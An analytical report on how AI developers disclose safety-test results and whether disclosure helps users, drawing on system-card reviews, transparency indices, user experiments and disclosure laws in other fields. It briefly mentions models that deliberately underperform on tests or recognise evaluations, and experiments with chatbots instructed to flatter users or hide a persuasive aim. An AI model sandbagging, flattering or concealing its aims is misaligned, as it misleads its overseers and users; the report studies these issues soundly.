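In the first row, a flag raises the chance of danger from 20% to 75%, while a clean result lowers it only to 10%. Both results are useful, but few people would call a model safe if it had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Weak elicitation, evaluation awareness and small samples all cause a test to miss a larger share of dangerous models, as in the second row, which makes a clean result very weak evidence of safety.

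The easy quiz fits the pattern Ho and Berg described. Specialists can be reassured when a model fails it, but they learn little when a model passes. Developers can no longer get that reassurance because their models now pass such quizzes.

To use this table for a real model, a specialist would need to know how many dangerous models the test misses, and that figure is rarely available. Evaluators can estimate it by building models with a known hidden fault and checking whether their methods find it. UK AISI ran an exercise of this kind in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. If a developer published such an estimate beside each clean result, other specialists could judge much better how far to trust the result.

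## What published reports contain and what they omit

Developers' reports often leave out how human experts do on the test questions, along with other facts much simpler than how often a test misses a dangerous model. A reader who doesn't know what a good report contains will not notice that these facts are missing. Several research teams have therefore listed what developers should disclose and checked published documents against their lists.

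### Three reports and a checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked only at benchmarks meant to show whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They compared the reports against STREAM, a reporting standard they had all helped write. STREAM came out after the reports, so the companies could not have followed it. It has 23 criteria, counting each set of alternative criteria as one.

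| Group of criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | How many questions there are, of what type, and who or what marks the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to draw out its full ability |
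| Performance | Typical scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or why a human comparison would not make sense |
| Interpretation | What the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed |

None of the reports did very well, even with partial credit. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

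But the companies had different gaps. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one, so each company could have improved a lot by copying its rivals. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating which results would have led to a different conclusion. Companies may have had security reasons for some of these omissions. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies could black out the pathogen's name in a sample question and show the details of elicitation to an outside body that would vouch for them.

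Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was the best Gemini so far but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes that result slightly unfair to them, but comparing Gemini with experts is still much more informative than comparing it with older models.

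OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no improvement. OpenAI used an easy format, in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later ran both models in the format they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The designers had not yet published that recommendation when the o3 report came out, so OpenAI did not ignore it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easy format might hide progress, just as it clearly explained a change it had made to another test.

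The Opus 4 report gave the model's score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not show any of the questions. Even a virologist could not tell from the score whether the model had recalled facts or planned a procedure.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report was probably worse. Their scores also involve judgement. Two of the three researchers assessed most tests separately, all three then settled disagreements, and they invited each company's safety team to object before finalising the scores. A high score would show only that a report was complete, because a report could meet all 23 criteria while describing a test that measures nothing useful. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for published test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation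 as evidence of a rigorous test.

### Results with and without safeguards

Ordinary users use a model with its mitigations in place, but an attacker may get past them by jailbreaking the model, training it further or stealing it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results both with and without mitigations, because the right response depends on the two results together.

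| | The released model refuses dangerous requests | The released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without safeguards find no dangerous ability | Low risk, probably even if anyone can download the model | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Tests without safeguards find dangerous ability | Perhaps safe as an online service, if the company protects the model from theft and tampering | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

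A reader needs two facts to place a model in the table: its ability, which determines the row, and its refusal rate, which determines the column.

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured ability and compliance separately in four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models would answer. They then had GPT-4o turn these into open requests, kept the 39 that a filter flagged as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 looked equally dangerous on the multiple-choice questions, with 70% to 75% of answers correct, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. With 39 requests, GPT-4o's true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, but the difference from o1 is still clear.

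Even with both results, readers need to know how high a score is acceptable before they can decide what to do. If a company should accept no more than 60% correct, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before release, but if the limit is 80%, all four models might have been fit to release.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published about their 2024 models and found that only OpenAI's report on o1 compared results with and without safeguards in detail. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, and said that refusals had become more frequent but gave no rate. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but did not say how often it refused, and gave no results for the version it released. Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, in which it reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users but did not say which version it had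 tested.

A company that can show its model has no dangerous abilities doesn't need refusal rates to show that the release is safe, so it could arguably publish only the ability results. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still indicate whether the company's safeguards would hold on its next model, which may be more dangerous. That is a good reason for governments and researchers to want both results, but a weaker one for users of the current model.

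Companies' reports have since improved. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, describes nine companies' reports as of June 2026. Meta's report on Muse Spark, its flagship model, has 19 pages on chemical and biological risk. Meta rated that risk as high without safeguards and as moderate or lower with them, a pair of findings missing from its sentence on Llama 3.1. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also reported some use of model versions that had lost some or all of their tendency to refuse requests.

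### Why strong scores might still mean safety

Critics of the 2025 reports complained that companies rarely explained why a model with strong scores was safe. OpenAI's report on o3 is an example. It gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI considered one test close to saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its High level, at which they could help novices create known biological threats, but had not reached it. It did not explain what o3 still lacked.

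OpenAI may have had a good explanation, for instance that a novice would fail in the laboratory whatever advice he got from o3. Because OpenAI did not state its reason, virologists could not debate it, check the conclusion, or tell what score would have changed it.

OpenAI had internal thresholds that would indicate a dangerous level of ability, but according to Reed and colleagues it could have shared them more publicly. Anthropic published a threshold for many of its tests but did not explain how it combined the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that experts have to weigh mixed evidence and that no formula can replace their judgement. They still want companies to describe in advance the kind of evidence that would raise their estimate of the risk, though companies could revise that description later.

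None of the three companies appears to have published a direct reply to this criticism, but their later reports partly address it. OpenAI now treats its models as High in biology, and Anthropic required strong safeguards for Claude Opus 4.7 because it found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached the CB-1 threshold. Neither company still claims that strong scores at that level are harmless, so instead of justifying that claim, each has to show that its safeguards work.

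OpenAI said it did not rate GPT-5.5 at the next level up, Critical, in biology because the model fell below numerical thresholds, set in advance, on the laboratory and design tests most relevant to that level. Specialists can dispute those thresholds, whereas the o3 report gave them nothing comparable to dispute. Google DeepMind also gave a reason for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though only in words, saying that the model's answers were accurate and usable but not new or complete enough at the critical stages to help attackers significantly.

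In another respect, reports have become less informative. The Future of Life Institute found no trial comparing volunteers with and without a chatbot for any of the nine flagship models. Anthropic ran such trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. This especially hurts lay readers, because "people with the chatbot did twice as well" is much easier to understand than a score of 0.81 on a virus task.

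### Models released without results

Many models have no published safety results. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had these results available by launch.

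The method makes these shares look lower than a count of major models would. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested the largest of ten related models and published the result would score one out of ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using the shares to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their models differently. It gave no figure for American companies. A company that published nothing may still have run tests.

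It also found that, however one counts versions, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control. The Chinese company Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% for its model GLM-5 on a test of finding software flaws, but only to show how capable the model was. Outside China, the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for the French model Mistral Large 3.

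Users cannot connect some published results to a product. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and rated nine of them as medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the results CAICT has reported are anonymous. SemiAnalysis points out that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish assessments based on a model's abilities. That probably explains part of the lack of published assessments, but not all of it, because the leading American companies published theirs before any law required them to.

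### Transparency scores and framework ratings

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover training data, computing power and effects on society as well as safety tests. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

That fall exaggerates the decline in openness, or is at least an unreliable measure of it. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. They also had to collect the information for six companies themselves, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

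According to the index, companies generally reported that they had tested for risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model worked out the answers or repeated them from its training data.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed much more than those that sell to consumers, and IBM scored highest, with 95. This fits the theory that sellers disclose more when more of their buyers can understand the information, though the two groups also differ in other ways. IBM's score does not show that its models are safer than other companies' models.

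*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best score on each criterion would get 54%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and some of the raters had helped to devise it. The ratings also cover companies' promises rather than their conduct. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so when a report under one of these frameworks calls a risk "acceptable", readers have little to check.

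Companies also change their frameworks between reports, often without clear notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks. For 64% of the significant changes, a reader could not have learned from the company's own account of the revision what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a change counts as announced whenever the account mentions that kind of commitment at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left these unannounced more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%).

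An AI system did the first round of coding for this study, and Zhu individually reviewed only about a third of the entries, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. Companies can do better. Anthropic, for example, has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes but not to list them.

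### Before and after SB 53

No published study appears to have compared developers' test reports from before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 came into force, in a way that could isolate the law's effect. The closest comparison is between the grades the Future of Life Institute gave developers in December 2025 and in the summer of 2026. Of the five American companies, Meta rose from D to D+, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades, and xAI fell from D to F. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the institute's table, although the accompanying text still gives it a C+.

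These grades are poor evidence about the law because they also cover matters such as military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. The summer edition added two indicators and a member to the grading panel. The xAI report the panel assessed dates from November 2025, before the law applied.

The evidence that the law affected frameworks is stronger. Zhu found that Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework, whose changelog begins in December 2025, and that its promise to explain updates within thirty days follows the California statute almost word for word. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

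The case that SB 53 changed what developers publish about their tests is much weaker. Meta's move from one sentence to a long report fits the law's timing, but Meta had also changed its leadership and its attitude to the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already suggested, before the law took effect, that Meta's new framework might lead to fuller disclosure. Reed and colleagues also had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed. The law may have helped, but nobody has shown that it did.

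Researchers could learn more about the law's effect by applying STREAM to reports from before and after January 2026, including reports from companies the law does not cover. The effect is probably small at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose reports already went far beyond the summaries California requires. It is likely to be larger at a company that would otherwise publish nothing, but even there it may be small, because a summary only slightly longer than Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 might comply.

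## How users respond to information about AI systems

Fuller reports would help users directly only if users chose a safer model or used their current one more carefully as a result. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which ordinary people read a real system card and then chose a model or answered questions about it. Researchers have tested simpler kinds of information, including quality labels for AI systems, warnings about a chatbot's behaviour, and a short card summarising a long report. None of the three experiments most relevant to disclosure used a frontier model's safety results or involved a risk of catastrophe.

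### Choosing among systems of hidden quality

Erlei and colleagues simulated a lemons market for AI in which 330 people, recruited online, each made thirty decisions with two possible answers. Ten were about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned money for every correct answer and learned immediately whether the answer was right. Each decision came with ten new systems, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

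Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants were not told how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. With full disclosure, participants also saw a data-quality label, which identified all the bad systems. Only one group, of 30 people, received full disclosure, and nine of its ten systems were bad. The other six groups had 50 people each.

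The table shows the chance that a randomly picked system is right, with and without the accuracy label, and the improvement the label produced.

| Bad systems out of ten | Any system picked at random is right | One with a high accuracy label is right | Extra correct answers out of ten with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

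People who saw the accuracy label did not delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they did. The label helped most when bad systems were rare. In the worst market, three out of every four systems with a high accuracy label were bad, so people would have done better to answer alone. In earlier studies, unaided accuracy on these tasks was 50% to 60%. Participants in that market still delegated about a third of their decisions, with or without the label. People without labels learned surprisingly little from thirty rounds of instant feedback. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

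Full disclosure added about three correct answers out of ten. Participants almost never chose a bad system, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Delegating everything would have given them about five more correct answers out of thirty. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but did not measure any of these. Some participants may have been bored by clicking "delegate" thirty times.

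The researchers also make the plausible suggestion that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than exhaustive reports, but their experiment doesn't show this. Full disclosure in the experiment consisted of two simple labels, much less information than a 200-page system card, and it worked far better than the accuracy label alone in the only market where they tried both.

The experiment favored labels in other ways. The information on every label was accurate, and the bad systems were implausibly bad, performing no better than a coin toss. Real AI products probably differ less, so labels would help people less. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that people might also underestimate risks, even under full disclosure, if the bad systems were unsafe rather than inaccurate.

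### Warnings about a chatbot already in use

Many people learn about a chatbot's faults only after they have started using it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether a warning helps at that point. In their experiment, 2,610 people each talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

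One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI. Two others saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of these two warnings also said that this harms relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged whether they had been in the right, and rated their willingness to apologise, make amends or change.

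The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table gives the effects of the two warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
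| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The effects are small even on trust. A typical person who saw the longer warning trusted the chatbot about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of the group with no label. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but do not reliably reduce its influence on them. They worry that warnings could therefore give a false sense of protection.

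Their evidence for this gap is weaker than their title suggests. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.09, though only the first effect was statistically significant. The researchers decided in advance to treat a warning as having no meaningful effect only if the confidence interval excluded any improvement of 0.15 or more. Neither warning met that standard for people's belief that they were in the right. For willingness to repair the relationship, the longer warning met it and the shorter one narrowly missed. The warnings may have slightly reduced the chatbot's influence, but a large reduction is unlikely.

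The researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings did not change that feeling. They also suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it flatters them.

Another experiment shows that some disclosures reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, the conversation raised people's support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, support rose by about the same amount, 13.1 points. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

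The AI label probably failed because it contained no new information. In every group, at least 98% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI. The instructions gave participants new information about the conversation they were about to have. The flattery warning was vaguer, describing only what the chatbot "may" do. It also concerned people's opinions of themselves, which may be harder to correct than their opinions of a policy.

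Disclosing the chatbot's instructions removed only half of its influence, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. The effect also depends on the company telling the truth about the instructions.

### A short card and a full report

People may also need arguments to object to an AI system or defend it. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of supplying them. Its 235 American participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public selected to match the national population in age, sex and race.

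The researchers invented two AI systems for a supermarket, one that recognised customers' faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. Each participant received a full impact assessment report on one system and a short card on the other. The card listed the system's benefits, its risks and their remedies, the data it used and its risk level under the EU AI Act. Participants then wrote an email for or against each system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the company using the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

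| Group | Rating with report | Rating with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better-rated emails in less time with the card. Members of the public who used the card got higher ratings than compliance experts who used the report, which suggests the format mattered more than expertise. In the public group, 70% preferred the card. Some participants found it too simple, and one developer suspected that something was missing from the big picture.

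The ratings measure how well people used the document, but the study did not check whether they had correctly understood the facts about the system. An email scored highly if it was specific, made a clear recommendation and drew on points about risks, data, benefits and remedies. The card set out these points under separate headings, so a participant could do well by copying one from each. Bogucka and colleagues also wrote both documents, and a better-written report might have narrowed the gap.

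### Why labels worked better than warnings

The results of these three experiments are compatible because participants had different options. In the market experiment, people could act on a label immediately by picking another system, and they earned more if they picked well. People discussing a quarrel had only one chatbot, and the warning gave them a reason to doubt it but didn't tell them what to do about that. People writing about a supermarket system needed points to make, and the card made them easy to find.

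Safety results are therefore most likely to influence users if they appear as a simple, comparable rating when people choose a model. Erlei and colleagues showed their labels when participants moved the cursor over a system, whereas a system card is a separate document that few users will open. A general warning that AI can be dangerous would probably have as little effect as the plain AI banner. A specific warning might do more, particularly if users can act on it, for instance by denying a model with a record of unauthorised payments access to their bank account.

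Such a rating is much harder to supply for frontier models than it was in the experiment, where the researchers knew exactly how good each system was. Developers choose their own tests, and even specialists disagree about the results.

### Safety ratings and the missing test of system cards

The closest test of a safety rating so far used household products. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. Higher ratings increased people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and the value they put on it. The labels did not describe real products, so the experiment does not show whether people can recognise a wrong rating.

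Participants judged products without a label much like those with a middling one, which is evidence against the theory of unravelling. If buyers assume that an unlabelled product is of average quality, a company with a below-average product does better by publishing nothing. That is an argument for mandatory disclosure. However, in an earlier version of the experiment, Pfeuffer had people judge the unlabelled products before they saw any labels, so they had no reason to suspect a seller of hiding a bad rating. Buyers who knew that labels were common might be more suspicious.

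People also care about some kinds of information more than others. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), Zhu, Stroud and colleagues asked 340 American patients to choose between imaginary labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, checks by a clinician and an advantage over ordinary care each raised the likelihood of trust by 14% to 19%.

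Patients responded more to approval by a regulator than to whether the company looked for faults in advance or only reacted to them. Much of a system card concerns this sort of risk management, and the American disclosure laws do not provide for a regulator to approve frontier models.

*Building Trust* (2026), a study in Michigan, found that members of the public want labels for medical AI, but this doesn't show that they would understand them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans how far safety testing can prevent harm, before and after they read articles about AI. Describing AI in human terms made little difference to their views, but articles about catastrophic dangers changed them substantially. Although the participants didn't read test results, readers of a safety report might likewise respond to its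 tone more than to its evidence.

Several researchers have proposed more readable formats. *GardenBench* (2026) describes benchmark results as increasingly hard for the public to interpret. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes a nutrition-style label for AI that links to the underlying evidence. *Evaluation Cards* includes a plain-language mode, which interviewees generally liked. But liking a format is weak evidence of understanding it, and a clear summary of a poor test could make people more confident in an unreliable result.

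A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give some people the short summary of Tern, the invented model, and others the long one. They could ask both groups whether the score of 0.78 came from the version on sale, what the outside evaluator found and how safe the model seemed, then compare the answers with those of specialists. If readers of the long summary understood more but also thought Tern much more dangerous than specialists did, candid companies would have good reason to worry about losing customers.

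Researchers would also need to test whether users act on results when the danger is to other people. Erlei and colleagues paid participants for their own correct answers, and Pfeuffer asked people about products for their own use. Ibrahim and colleagues studied harm to the other person in a quarrel, and their warnings had no detectable effect on people's willingness to make amends. How people respond to warnings in a quarrel is a poor guide to how they would respond to warnings about biological weapons. A closer test could offer participants a more capable AI system that earns them more but puts a stranger's payment at risk. If a clear risk rating did not change many people's choices, better summaries alone would do little to make users favour models that are safer for others.

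## What compulsory disclosure has achieved in other fields

Laws already make lenders, restaurants, surgeons and drug companies disclose information, and researchers have measured what some of these laws achieved. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the general record is dismal. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure requires too much of everyone. It works only if lawmakers work out what people need to know, companies explain it, and people notice the explanation, understand it and use it well in a decision they may face only once. A person might also study one notice carefully, but nobody can study all the notices they receive in a year. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler notices would help much, because the choices are complicated and a short notice has to omit things that matter.

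In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure can work when it fits into decisions that people already make. Users need information they care about, in a form they understand, when they are choosing. Enough of them must then choose differently for companies to notice, and companies must be able to respond by improving the product. Their model case was the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that their view of these grades relied exclusively on evidence from Los Angeles. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the Los Angeles grades as a success, so the quality of that evidence matters a good deal.

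### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score.

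*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection records, tax data and hospital data to study restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display them, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A (about $15,000 a year for an average one), rose by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

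The higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. After the grade cards were introduced, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, and Jin and Leslie thought that inspectors were probably ignoring occasional violations to give restaurants the grade. They therefore relied on the hospital data to show that hygiene had improved.

Ho and colleagues at first believed the hospital result. They had planned to use the same measure in a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, but found that admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% effect reliably. When they collected more data to learn why Los Angeles had been different, they found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began, apparently because of contamination at one large egg ranch. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, and Jin and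 Leslie's data began in 1995. Jin and Leslie had also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, although the north had largely escaped the outbreak.

Salmonella was already declining across southern California when Los Angeles began grading restaurants. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the reported rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties, they found much the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours and corrected a flaw in the statistical model.

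Jin and Leslie replied in 2019 that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen markedly compared with northern and central California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of the south was insignificant, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the drop appeared everywhere at once, in the first quarter of 1998. The objection is stronger because, by Jin and Leslie's own figures, restaurants in the sample had no card for about 85% of that quarter, as inspectors needed months to visit them all. Some restaurants may have cleaned up in anticipation, but that is very unlikely to have protected diners in San Diego.

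The critics have the stronger argument. They did not re-examine revenue or inspection scores, so it is still reasonable to believe that diners paid attention to the cards, but there is little good evidence that the cards prevented illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study. In 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified, officials or commentators cited the finding on illness, which nobody had re-examined for almost 15 years.

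Other evidence supports the finding that diners respond to hygiene scores. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) studied scores posted on the review site Yelp. According to a conference summary of the paper, posting the scores in San Francisco reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one became less likely to receive another.

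Restaurant grades also test unravelling, the idea that sellers will disclose without a law. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to have their grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. A letter grade is about as easy to understand as a disclosure can be, so expecting AI developers to reveal everything about far more obscure tests without a law would be optimistic.

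### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, because otherwise the surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked the worst. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the state's database does not record.

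Suppose a surgeon has 100 possible patients. Ninety have a 2% chance of dying if she operates, and ten have a 20% chance. If she operates on all of them, an average of 3.8 will die. If she turns away the ten difficult cases, her death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%. But if those ten patients have a 40% chance of dying without surgery, an average of 5.8 of the original 100 will die, two more than if she had operated on everyone. Her published record will still improve unless the state's adjustment accounts for what made the ten cases difficult.

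To detect this, researchers have to follow the patients surgeons turn away as well as those they accept. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) did so by studying elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Because a heart attack is an emergency, hospitals have little control over which of these patients they admit, but many of the patients later become candidates for bypass surgery. The study compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

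After publication began, heart attack patients in the two states became more likely to have a bypass, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, had no more bypasses and fewer angioplasties, a less invasive treatment for blocked arteries. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant increase among sicker patients in only one of two versions of the analysis. Average hospital spending per patient rose by about 4%.

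One benefit of the report cards was that severely ill patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues nevertheless concluded that publication had made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. They still found the main harms to sicker patients when they used only three nearby states for comparison. But their data end in 1994, and they mention anecdotal evidence that hospitals later took steps to improve.

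Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion because they looked only at patients who had surgery. When Dranove and colleagues did the same, they too found falling death rates. Anyone who judges an AI disclosure law by whether developers' published scores improve could make the same mistake, because developers can get better scores by choosing easier tests.

### Licence agreements that almost nobody opens

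Economists who defend the fine print in consumer contracts often argue that an "informed minority" of buyers protects the rest. If enough buyers read the terms and refuse bad ones, a seller that cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer everyone decent terms. Users who cannot interpret a system card might benefit in the same way from users who can.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to measure how many read the licence agreement. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened it, and most of those read only a small part. The 2009 version of the study counted anyone who had the page open for more than a second as a reader, so the true share of readers may have been even smaller.

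The minority in the theoretical literature is far larger. In a numerical example by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, who developed the argument for contract terms, a third of buyers was enough. Bakos and colleagues estimated that offering maintenance and support, a term buyers would like, would cost a software company more than losing every customer who reads the contract. That would probably still be true with ten times as many readers.

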